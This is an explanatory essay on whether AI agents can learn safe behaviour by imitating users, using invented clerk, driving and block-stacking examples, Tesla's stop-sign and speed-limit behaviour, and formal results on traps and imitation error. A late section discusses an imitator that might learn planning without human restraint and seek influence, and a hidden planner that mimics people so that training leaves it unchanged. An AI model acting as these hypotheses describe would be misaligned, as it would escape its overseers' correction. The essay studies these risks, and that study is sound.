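# Learning safe behaviour from what users do, and the danger of actions the learner cannot see

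## Learning what is safe by watching a user

Learning safety from user behaviour means having an AI program watch a person work and treat what that person does, or usually does, as permitted. The designers record someone competent doing the job and build the program to stay within what that person would do, rather than trying to list every forbidden act. The approach draws on imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs to copy a demonstrator, and on a smaller theoretical literature about how a program can avoid irreversible mistakes while it is still learning.

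Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on the control of AI systems, describes a "copycat", an agent that works out what its user would do next and does the same. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user would never plot to take over the world, neither would the copycat, and nobody has to foresee such a plot and forbid it. Christiano thinks the proposal is more sensible than it first appears, but concludes that it is seriously flawed because machines can rarely copy a person exactly.

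### Why take safety from behaviour

The obvious alternative to watching a user is to write the rules down, but it is hard to know when the list is complete, because people have never put into words much of what they know about avoiding harm. For a program that pays bills, the list might forbid payments above a limit, payments to unknown accounts and duplicate payments, and still miss something. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which hardly anyone could specify even though anyone can show it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends imitation for such cases, in which an expert can easily demonstrate the behaviour but cannot turn it into code.

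The same difficulty arises in office work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, imagine a woman who looks after fussy clients for an expensive travel agency. When a client wants a restaurant, she sends her colleagues four yes-or-no answers about whether the place should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She varies the answers from night to night because many clients like variety, and she could not write down the probabilities she is using. But those probabilities matter, because a client who demands a Michelin star every time will quit after one dinner without it. A programmer who asked her for the rules would learn very little, but a program could estimate the probabilities from enough of her past answers.

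Another alternative is to let the program find out for itself. Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by trial and error, gives a program a numerical reward after each action so that it can learn which actions earn the most. Some errors, however, cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with an environment that has only two actions. As long as the agent takes action *a*, it earns 1 point per step. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns 0 points per step forever, whatever it does next. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. If the agent does not know which environment it is in, either first action could be the wrong one. Over *n* steps, the wrong choice loses about *n* points compared with the best possible behaviour, so the average loss per step never shrinks, however long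 the agent goes on learning. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent can tell the two environments apart only by taking an action that may trap it in the state with no reward.

Theorists have mostly worked around the problem. Some assume that the environment contains no fatal mistakes. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one, or measure performance in a way that ignores past disasters. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general environments include a phase of random exploration and eventually fall into every trap they meet. That may be tolerable in a video game, but not for a spaceship or a surgical operation, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters about the real thing. Cohen and colleagues make the same distinction between a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash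 and one with "only one car to burn". Their other example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would anticipate everything that clients might need.

An agent in such an environment needs to know something about the dangers before it acts. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can already do, somebody has this knowledge, so the problem is how to give it to the machine. One way is to write a formal specification, but this has the wet cup problem. The other is to involve a person while the agent learns, which Kosoy prefers because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

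Learning from users is also practical because developers can obtain a great deal of recorded behaviour. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, although few people described it that way. His examples were object recognition, translation and transcription systems, which copied human labellers, translators and transcribers. Companies have since turned to ordinary office work. According to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*, Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the computers of its US staff. An internal memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work". But the supply depends on the people who provide it. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee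 activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta suspended the programme after workers protested and a leak exposed the collected information inside the company.

Finally, learning from behaviour seems to let a designer get a good deal wrong about the user and still rule out the worst outcomes. Arbital's *Act based agents*, another of Christiano's essays, argues that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user is not something the user would do. This seems right for gross harms, but a vague understanding of the user is not enough to judge whether she would have made a payment that differs from a thousand harmless ones in one detail.

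### The terms

A *learning agent* is a program that chooses actions and uses data to change how it chooses them. A simple example is a mail filter that moves messages to the junk folder and adjusts whenever its owner moves one back.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability that a person or program will take each action in each situation. The travel agent's policy for one client might be to ask for a Michelin star every time and for vegetarian dishes two nights in three. A person can have a policy in this sense without being able to state it.

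The *record* is everything the learner receives about the user's situation and actions. In Meta's programme it consisted of the mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. A *demonstration* is a recorded stretch of user behaviour that the agent learns from, such as a log of one drive across town showing the view from the windscreen and the steering wheel's angle at each moment.

*Imitation learning* trains an agent to act as the demonstrator acted, as when a program learns to steer from a hundred such drives. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom the field calls "the expert". The simplest version is behavioural cloning. It treats the demonstrations as a set of pairs (*s*, *a*), each a situation and the action the expert took in it, and looks for the policy π that makes those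 actions most probable. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

with the sum running over all the recorded pairs. Suppose the record contains one situation four times, and the user answered "yes" three times and "no" once. If the policy says "yes" with probability *p*, the quantity to minimise is −3 log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 3/4. The cloned agent will say "yes" three times in four, and it will do so in every case that the record does not distinguish from those four.

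According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the correct action for a situation can be read directly from the data. Fitting the demonstrations closely does not show that either assumption holds.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. A program that watches a driver brake for every pedestrian and hurry on empty roads might conclude that she puts other people's lives above her own time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the aim as recovering the expert's reward function, the numerical score that her behaviour would maximise, and warns that the problem is inherently ambiguous. The driver might, for example, brake for pedestrians only because she wants to avoid fines.

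A *safety constraint* is a limit on what the agent may do, whatever it would gain by going beyond it. For example, a delivery robot may have to keep off a railway line even if using the line would save time. An agent that learns constraints from demonstrations, rather than copying the actions, can safely do things that were never demonstrated. In the driving experiments in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), the demonstrations showed cars that always turned left or right. An agent that imitated them could only turn, while one that inferred constraints from the turns could also drive straight on.

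A *trap* is a state whose harm no later action can undo. Kosoy's second state, which gives 0 points forever, is a formal example. A wiped disk that held the only copy of a file is an everyday example.

### One keyboard for two

In the simplest setting, the user and the agent share a single output channel, such as a keyboard. At any moment, either the user types or the agent sends the same keystrokes through software, and the receiving machine gets the same signals either way. Christiano suggests picturing a user who operates the AI by remote control, so that her outputs have exactly the same format as the AI's.

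In this setting, nobody has to translate the user's actions into the agent's, because pressing Enter is the same action for both. The user and the agent also take turns, so it is always clear whose action came before a result. Kosoy's model has both features. On each round, the agent either acts or hands the decision to a human adviser (called delegation), and both choose from the same set of actions.

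Both difficulties return when a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person has a five-fingered hand and the robot has a gripper, so someone has to decide which gripper movement counts as doing what the person did. Getting this wrong is dangerous in itself. *SafeMimic* (2025), a study of robots that learn from videos of people, notes that several earlier systems tracked a person's pose and had the robot reproduce the actions without checking for collisions that could damage the robot or its surroundings. The person and the robot also act at the same time, so if the soup does not boil over, the reason may be that the robot stirred it well or that the person turned down the heat.

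When the user and the agent act through the same keyboard, they can take the same actions, but the user can still draw on information the agent lacks. The user can look out of the window, remember last week or ask a colleague. Christiano raises this problem in *Against mimicry* but does not think it serious, because the agent can try to predict what the user will do from whatever readings it has, and the missing information adds uncertainty to the prediction.

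### The clerk and the invoices

Suppliers sometimes change banks and write to their customers with new account details. Fraudsters send similar letters in the suppliers' names to get the next payment sent to them. In an invented example, a clerk in a firm's accounts department handles 1,000 invoices whose bank details have changed, of which 960 are genuine and 40 are fraudulent. She phones each supplier to ask about the change, then pays the genuine invoices and rejects the fraudulent ones. Money paid to a fraudster cannot be recovered, so a wrong payment leads into a trap.

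The firm wants a learning agent to take over the work. The agent would use the clerk's screen and the same two buttons, one to pay and one to reject, so the agent and the clerk share an output channel. The agent's record contains the 1,000 invoices and the clerk's click on each. She makes her calls on a desk phone, and the record contains nothing about them.

### The argument for safety

Someone who proposed to put the agent in the clerk's chair could defend the plan as follows.

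1. What the user does is safe.
2. The agent will do what the user does.
3. The same recorded action has the same consequences whoever takes it.

Therefore the agent is safe.

People who find the copycat reassuring are usually thinking of the first two premises, which are open to objections about dangerous habits and imperfect copying. But those premises cover only what the user and the agent do, while the conclusion is about what happens as a result. The third premise has to connect the two, and it becomes doubtful when the user does something the record omits.

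Each premise has a counterpart in the formal literature. Kosoy assumes that, in every state, the adviser has zero probability of taking an action that enters a trap. The model also requires that she take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, so that the agent has something to learn from her. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of the claim that the agent will do what the user does. Under their assumptions, if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator is in charge instead. This gives a kind of safety against disasters that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

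Kosoy stipulates that the adviser's action "affects the environment in the same way as if it was taken directly" by the agent. The model has a single function that takes the current state and an action and returns the probabilities of the next state, regardless of who acted. The third premise is therefore true by definition in the model, but the firm would have to check whether it is true of the clerk's two buttons.

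## Treating what users usually do as safe

The first premise of the argument for safety was that what the user does is safe. In practice, designers often rely on a looser premise, that what the user *usually* does is safe. "Usually" can refer to at least four different rules. To state them, let *u*(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the user takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) the number of times she does so in the record.

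The most-common rule makes the agent take whichever action the user takes most often:

choose the *a* with the largest *u*(*a* | *s*).

The threshold rule permits every action that the user takes often enough:

permit *a* if *u*(*a* | *s*) ≥ θ,

where θ is a cut-off that the designer picks, such as 5%. The ever-done rule permits anything the user has done in that situation, even once:

permit *a* if *N*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 1.

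The matching rule makes the agent's own policy π copy the user's frequencies:

π(*a* | *s*) = *u*(*a* | *s*).

Behavioural cloning aims at the matching rule, which is why a cloned agent says "yes" three times in four when the user did.

Suppose a user ends 70% of her emails to clients with "Kind regards", 26% with "Best wishes" and 4% with "Cheers". Under the most-common rule, the agent writes "Kind regards" every time. A 5% threshold also permits "Best wishes", and the ever-done rule permits all three. Under the matching rule, the agent ends one email in 25 with "Cheers".

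The threshold and ever-done rules only give the agent a list of permitted actions, so it needs another way to choose among them, usually a goal. If the agent earns a higher score for sounding friendly, the ever-done rule lets it write "Cheers" to every client, although the user did so only 4% of the time. The most-common rule selects a single action, but designers who use it may be tempted to assume that the user's most likely action is also her best one, which is a stronger claim than that it is safe.

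### Testing the rules

A common habit can be unsafe. For example, a driver might roll through a stop sign at a quiet junction 90% of the time and stop the other 10%. Under the most-common rule, the agent never stops, so it drives worse than she does. The threshold and ever-done rules permit both actions, so an agent that earns a higher score for short journeys will roll through every time. Under the matching rule, the agent at least stops as often as she does. None of the four rules can identify stopping as the safe action, because they use only frequency.

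In an emergency, the agent needs an action that users rarely take. In 10,000 recorded minutes of motorway driving, the driver brakes hard twice, both times because a lorry ahead has shed its load. If the agent's description of the situation includes the load on the road, the driver braked hard both times that situation occurred, and all four rules lead to braking. If the description covers only the type of road, the speed and the weather, the driver brakes hard in 0.02% of cases. Under the most-common rule, the agent then never brakes hard, and the 5% threshold forbids it from doing so. The ever-done rule permits hard braking, but also permits it on a clear road with a coach close behind. Under the matching rule, the agent brakes hard at random about once every 5,000 minutes, whatever is in front of the car.

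The record may also contain no emergencies. If they occur on average once every 10,000 minutes, a record of 10,000 minutes has a 37% chance of containing none, since 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37. The ever-done rule then doesn't permit the braking that the agent needs, because the record has no example of it.

A sequence of actions can lead into a trap even when the user often takes each action in it. Suppose a user keeps one copy of each old document on her laptop and another on a server. When she tidies the laptop, she deletes a copy 40% of the time, leaves it alone 30% and archives it 30%. She treats the server copies in the same proportions, but never deletes both copies of one document. Suppose also that the agent's description of the situation covers only the copy it is dealing with. The most-common rule then deletes every laptop copy and every server copy, destroying all the documents. The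 matching rule destroys 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). The threshold and ever-done rules permit each deletion.

Memory would help in this case. If the description includes what has happened to the other copy, the record contains no case in which she deleted the last one, so under all four rules the agent leaves it alone. But twenty steps with two choices each give 1,048,576 possible histories, and a record of 1,000 tasks can contain at most about 0.1% of them. An agent that may complete only the sequences its user has completed can do very little that is new, while one that judges each step separately can combine harmless steps into a disaster. The designer has to decide which situations count as the same, and the four rules do not help with that decision.

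### How repetition changes the risk

An act that is safe enough for one person may be unsafe for a program, because the program will do it far more often. If an act leads to disaster with probability *p* each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* repetitions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm is about 0.2% for 20 repetitions and about 99.3% for 50,000. A user who has done the act 20 times has almost certainly come to no harm, so her record shows no sign of danger. If a company installs 1,000 copies of the agent, they reach 50,000 repetitions between them once each copy has done the act 50 times.

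A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After *n* repetitions without a disaster, the risk per repetition could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, because an act with that risk has about a 5% chance of causing no disaster in *n* repetitions (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). If the company will accept a 5% chance of any disaster over 50,000 repetitions, the risk per repetition must be about one in a million or less. To establish that from behaviour alone, the company would need about 3 million recorded repetitions without a disaster, more than any single user can supply.

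Copies of one program also share their mistakes, so the occasions may not be independent. A fraudster who finds a letter that deceives one copy can send it to all 1,000 on the same afternoon. Because such failures happen together, the chance of at least one disaster can be lower than the formula gives, but any disaster that does happen is much larger.

### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's driver-assistance software has rolled through stop signs in two cases. Engineers programmed the behaviour in one, and the software apparently learned it from drivers in the other.

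Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes "rolling stop", a function on up to 53,822 cars that let them drive through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The driver had to switch the function on. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla released the function in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the US road safety regulator.

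The rolling-stop function followed a designed rule whose conditions anyone could read and dispute, so the recall is not evidence that imitation spreads bad habits. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, but it did not state how many rolling stops the cars had made. Even a million rolling stops without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of 3 in a million per stop.

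*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive live-streamed in August 2023 with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Musk said that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs. The system had instead trained on video from Teslas on the road and mimicked human drivers. At one stop sign, the car slowed but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited Tesla's analysis of its data and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

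An imitator that had picked up a majority habit would be expected to behave this way, and Tesla's own explanation fits. But the evidence is one junction on one drive, and accounts of the 0.5% figure differ. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Musk first said 5%, and that his colleague corrected him and said that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. A driver who stops at nine signs in ten would then belong to the other 99.5%, so drivers could typically stop at any one sign far more than 0.5% of the time. If Kothari's wording is right, an agent that follows the matching rule stops at one sign in 200, and a 5% threshold forbids the lawful action, stopping, altogether.

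Tesla has since described a more selective approach. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators drove about 2 million miles in Europe to collect data for the network. This approach assumes that these chosen drivers drive safely, rather than that whatever users usually do is safe. That is easier to defend, but whoever chooses the drivers and video clips needs a standard of good driving other than how common a behaviour is.

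Stop signs remained one of the weaker areas in Tesla's 2025 tests on fixed routes through six European cities. The car passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (92.94%), the second-lowest rate among 24 kinds of road situation. A test failed if the safety driver intervened, which could happen for many reasons, so the 191 failures are not a count of rolling stops. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

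Code-writing programs can pick up bad habits in the same way. Suppose that most of the programs in the record build a database query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a search box directly into the command. An attacker can then type a command into the box, and the database will run it. The safe method passes the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. If the safe method is less common, a code-writing program that follows the most-common rule will write the unsafe version every time, and in far more software than any one programmer could produce. The unsafe version also works well when someone first writes it, so the record may contain nothing that marks it as a mistake.

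### Speeding with the traffic

Tesla's argument about speed relies more openly on what other drivers do. In its European application, Tesla asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. As evidence, it took 708 random samples of European driving in which the car was above the detected limit with at least one other vehicle nearby, and kept 680 after excluding slow traffic. The car was faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles in 12 of these samples and faster than the fastest vehicle in none. This supports the claim that the car speeds no more than its neighbours do, but the study does not address whether the neighbours' speed is safe.

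There is a serious argument for keeping up with traffic. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, reports Tesla's view that a car held strictly to the speed limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers are exceeding it. The safety of an action does depend partly on what others are doing, so a habit can be dangerous for the road as a whole and still be the least dangerous choice for one driver who cannot change the others. But the argument weakens as more cars copy the traffic around them, because they also influence how fast other cars go.

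Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, said that "speeding is very common in Finland" and so may also be very common when drivers use the system. Some of that speeding would come from a setting rather than from imitation, because drivers can set the system to go up to 50% above the detected limit, though no faster than 120 km/h on motorways.

Other governments have objected too. According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, the French transport minister refused the system in July 2026 because a car could do 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. France later allowed road tests. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed the option to set it above the limit, and a pedestrians' association in Brussels found speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. Countries that approved the system answer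 that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic rules. In late November, Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the EU meeting on the application had been moved to 15 December.

Tesla's collision rates are a better argument for its software than the comparison with neighbours. Tesla reports that cars using the software in North America have major collisions at rates 40–69% lower, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The software could crash less even if it has learned some bad habits, since it does not get tired or look at a phone. However, the figures are for the software with a person supervising it. Tesla also acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that the results are observational associations, not causal estimates. In any case,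 collision rates measure the results of the driving, so an argument based on them does not need the premise that common behaviour is safe.

### The block-stacking robot

The second premise, that the agent will do what the user does, is a difficulty even when the user's behaviour is perfectly safe. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but needs 10 seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

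Which behaviour is the closest imitation? One standard measure is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If *R*(*x*) is the probability that the robot produces outcome *x*, and *H*(*x*) is the probability that the human does, then

*D*(*R* ‖ *H*) = Σ *R*(*x*) ln [*R*(*x*) / *H*(*x*)].

Here is the calculation for two possible robots, treating the robot's failures as identical to the person's.

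| | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks the blocks in 3 seconds | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Pile collapses | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Stacks the blocks in 10 seconds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the human | 0 | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | infinite |

For the robot that always fails, the sum has one term, 1 × ln(1/0.05), which is ln 20. For the slow robot, the divergence is infinite because the calculation divides by the human's probability of a 10-second success, which is zero. It is infinite even if the robot stacks the blocks slowly once in a million attempts and fails the rest of the time, so the best imitation by this measure is to fail every time.

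The result is the same under other measures. The failing robot matches the person's behaviour in some trials, because the person sometimes fails, but the slow robot never matches it. If the person and the robot were equally likely to be at work, an observer who saw one trial could correctly guess which it was 97.5% of the time with the failing robot and 100% of the time with the slow one.

Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not solve the slow robot's problem. Behavioural cloning in effect minimises *D*(*H* ‖ *R*), which is infinite for every policy the robot has, because the person produces 3-second successes and the robot cannot. It therefore cannot be used to rank the policies. If we give the robot a tiny fixed probability of a fast success to make the divergence finite, the only way left to reduce it is to make the collapses as probable as possible, so the robot again fails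 as often as it can.

The designer wants a slow success, which the person never produces. Christiano concludes that imitation in such cases gives no guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want that guarantee anyway. The result depends on how the system approximates a target it cannot reach. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximisation, either by inferring the person's goal and pursuing it or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But he would like to avoid the problems of maximisation, so he also thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation. Proposals that limit how far an agent may depart from its user's policy also need a way to measure that departure.

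Sharing a keyboard removes part of this difficulty, since the agent can press every key that the user can, but it does not give the agent the user's skills. If a clerk can usually settle a disputed bill by reading a bad scan of a handwritten delivery note, and the agent cannot read it, the agent may come closest to copying her by giving up, as she sometimes does. Asking for a typed copy might be more useful, but if she never did that, it scores as badly as the slow stack of blocks.

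### How small errors compound

An agent that can reproduce each action may still drift away from the user's behaviour over a long task. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrations cover. If it recovers at once from each mistake, the expected number of bad steps in a task of *T* steps is ε*T*. But a mistake may take it somewhere the user never went. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. An imitator at the edge has little to copy, and its next action may take it further out.

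In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is bad. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, and a first mistake at step *t* spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding these up gives at most

ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

bad steps, which grows with the square of the task's length. With ε at 0.1%, the exact expected number is about 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a task of 200. An agent that recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2.

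Designers can reduce the drift by including recoveries in the demonstrations, or by having the user take over in situations the agent itself reaches. Harm growing with the square of the number of steps is also a worst case, and it depends on counting harm at every step. For a single trap, the relevant quantity is the probability of ever falling into it, and comparing complete tasks gives a tighter limit on that probability.

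Let *D* be the KL divergence *D*(*H* ‖ *R*) over whole histories of the task, with *H* now the user's distribution and *R* the imitator's. Assume that the user never enters the trap. If the imitator enters it with probability *q*, it has only 1 − *q* of its probability left for all the histories that the user could produce. *D* must then be at least ln[1/(1 − *q*)], which rearranges to

*q* ≤ 1 − e^(−*D*) ≤ *D*.

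The total *D* is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the user's own histories. If each step contributes 0.00001, a task of 100 steps has a *D* of 0.001, and the imitator's chance of entering the trap is at most 0.1%. Doubling the length of the task doubles this limit rather than quadrupling it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee about events that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator is of this general kind.

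So compounding error does not by itself defeat the second premise. But the limit is useful only when *D* is small, and for the block-stacking robot *D* is infinite. Even a small *D* may not be enough for an agent in constant use. If *D* is 0.001 per task, it adds up to 50 over 50,000 tasks, and the limit on the chance of at least one disaster is then practically 100%. The calculation also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions as it does to the user's, which is the third premise of the argument for safety.

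### Whether a good imitator learns to plan

In 2019 David Krueger raised a worry about imitators that copy people well, whereas the previous objections concern those that copy badly. A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations and trains on human decisions should arrive at something close to the process that produced them. That process includes planning, which means choosing among actions by considering what they would lead to. The learner is unlikely to get the process exactly right. People plan over a limited period and pursue their goals within limits, and the learner might pick up the planning without the limits. It could then pursue some goal much further than a person would, for example by gathering money or influence, which help with almost any goal. Krueger offered this as a possibility and was unsure how much it mattered.

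In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter reply to this argument and five related ones. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so they conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain in detail how the training would go so wrong.

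Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry as a claim about simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner might explain some human actions as optimal and then act optimally itself in similar situations. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to explain all its data. An explanation in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few situations and like people in the rest is more complex than one in which they always act like people. It would also be hard to assemble a record of only optimal actions, because humans generally cannot recognise them.

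They also think that the worry rests on confusing two ideas of competence. People work hard at things like wording a paper or manufacturing ever smaller chips. But even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing control of the world to guarantee a result, and a capable learner could tell the two apart. I think the central question in the dispute is whether human data contain enough evidence of human restraint to rule out the unrestrained explanation.

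A related argument is that a program able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might start to act for itself. Cohen and Hutter respond that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine might work out which emails would get a computer built, but the computer won't be built unless something sends them. An imitator uses the routine's output only to predict what a person would do next.

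These replies are most convincing for a learner that has finished learning. A neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the particular limits that people observe, and for a while it would be a planner with few limits. That matters little if the designers switch the program on only after training, but an agent that keeps learning while it works could act during that period. Cohen and Hutter do consider one way gradual training might go wrong, in which a planner inside the network imitates people only so that training will leave it unchanged. They expect training to gradually remove such a planner, because all it contributes is permission to output the human-like answer, and a constant "yes" would do as well. They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network.

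Their conclusion is also narrower than the premise that the agent will do what the user does. It concerns human extinction, and the argument works because no human has ever caused that. People often roll through stop signs, so a program that does the same is imitating them well, and being hard to distinguish from a person gives no protection. The argument also assumes an advanced imitator, so it doesn't cover the block-stacking robot, or a program that a company first trains to copy people and then trains by reward to outperform them. Cohen and Hutter consider sufficiently competent agents that plan over the long term a serious risk, and want regulators to restrict their spread.

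## What a record of user behaviour leaves out

Even a program that copied its user perfectly could copy only the actions that were recorded, and the clerk's phone calls were not. Other omissions can look similar in the data but need different remedies.

### Kinds of omission

An *offline action* is something the user does outside the recorded channel that affects the outcome. Examples include the clerk's call and a laboratory technician closing a gas valve by hand before she clicks "start" on her screen.

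*Missing information* is something the user knows and the learner does not. The clerk might have heard over lunch that a supplier had merged with another company and changed banks. Once somebody told the agent about the merger, it could decide as well as the clerk does. Information isn't enough to replace an offline action, because an agent that knew all about the gas valve would still need somebody to close it. The phone call involves both missing information and an offline action. The clerk could pass the supplier's answer to the agent, but somebody would have to call again for the next invoice.

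*Untraced reasoning* is thinking the user does with facts the learner also has. Suppose a manager must approve any invoice above £5,000, and a supplier sends three invoices for £4,900 each on the same day. A clerk adds them up in her head, suspects someone is dodging the limit, and rejects all three. The record contains every amount and rejection, but a learner could equally conclude that she distrusts this supplier. If she does the same sum another day and finds nothing odd, she clicks "pay", just as she would have without checking. A learner might work out her rule from enough varied examples, but they would not supply a fact it never receives, however many there were.

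*Protection by others* is work by other people that stops the user's mistakes from doing harm. If the IT department copies every file each night, a user can delete files carelessly and lose little. She may not know about the copies, so even a complete recording of her actions and thoughts could leave them out. The protection may also end when the agent takes over. The agent might run on a machine that the IT department does not back up, or make 2,000 payments a day, too many for the colleague who reviewed the clerk's 20.

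*Steps outside the recorded period* are actions the user takes in the recorded channel before the recording starts or after it stops. An engineer might test a change on a spare copy of a database on Monday and apply it to the live one on Tuesday. A recording of Tuesday alone shows the change but not the test. The same equipment would have captured the test if it had been running on Monday.

An *unavailable action* is one the user could not take. In the record, it looks the same as an action she chose not to take, because the record shows everything she did but not what her options were. Suppose the clerk's account does not allow her to freeze a supplier, so when she finds a fraud she can only reject the invoice. An agent with permission to freeze suppliers would find no freezes in 1,000 invoices, as if she had considered freezing the supplier each time and decided against it. In an essay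 on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who mistakes an unavailable action for a rejected one may infer that the person strongly wants to avoid it.

### Gaps that more data cannot fill

Gaps in a record matter less as the record grows if they are random, but not if it always misses the same kind of action. Suppose a clerk makes calls through her computer, and a faulty log loses one in ten at random. The remaining calls would still make her habit obvious. But if she makes the calls on a desk phone that the log doesn't cover, even ten years of data would contain none of them.

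Steinhardt and Evans make this point about the companies that hold the most behavioural data. Facebook and Google can follow a user for years, but their data are "incomplete in a very systematic way" because they cover only what the user does online. If a student reads course notes and Wikipedia on most days, the logs would probably include that. They are less likely to include her sitting the exam, passing the course and getting an internship as a result. Her emails might reveal some of these steps, but the data would still contain far more about her studying than about the goals it served.

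Most behavioural data consist of short snapshots of many people, which econometricians call repeated cross-sections, rather than panel data, which follow the same people over time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with election polls that question new people each time. If Clinton's support rises by 2 points after a speech, the polls cannot show whether, for example, 2% of voters switched to her from Trump, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away.

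Snapshots of people at work also don't show whether people doing different things are at different stages of one plan or following different plans. Suppose a company records many engineers for an hour each, and some are testing database changes while others are applying changes to the live system. The recordings wouldn't show whether every engineer tests first or only the careful ones do. An agent that learned from them could treat testing and applying as separate jobs, and apply changes without testing them.

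A developer may not notice the gap, because the agent could still predict the user well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program based on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A program that accounts for her goal could be right every time, but slight errors in how it represents that goal could bring it below 99%, and a developer who compared only the scores would then keep the wrong program. They accept that the way she does the task might reveal that she is working towards something. But this helps only if the record contains the clue, and an invoice does not record what the supplier said on the phone.

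### Factors the user knew and factors nobody knew

A hidden confounder is a factor missing from the record that influences both the user's recorded action and its result. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline ticket data in which prices and sales both rise during the holidays. If the data does not show when the holidays occur, a learner may infer that raising prices always increases sales.

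*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) divides hidden confounders by whether the expert can observe them. Its example is also about airline tickets. Seasonal demand and coming events are *expert-observable* because the staff who set profit margins know about them and use this knowledge, though the data omit it. Operating costs also affect the final price, but they are *expert-unobservable* because the staff don't know the current costs when they set the margin. The data omit these costs too.

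In simplified notation, their model of the recorded action is

*a* = *f*(*s*, *k*) + *w*,

where *s* is the recorded situation, *k* is what only the expert knows, *f* is the expert's way of choosing, and *w* is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner can see. The aim is to imitate *f*, so the learner should try to recover *k* and remove *w*.

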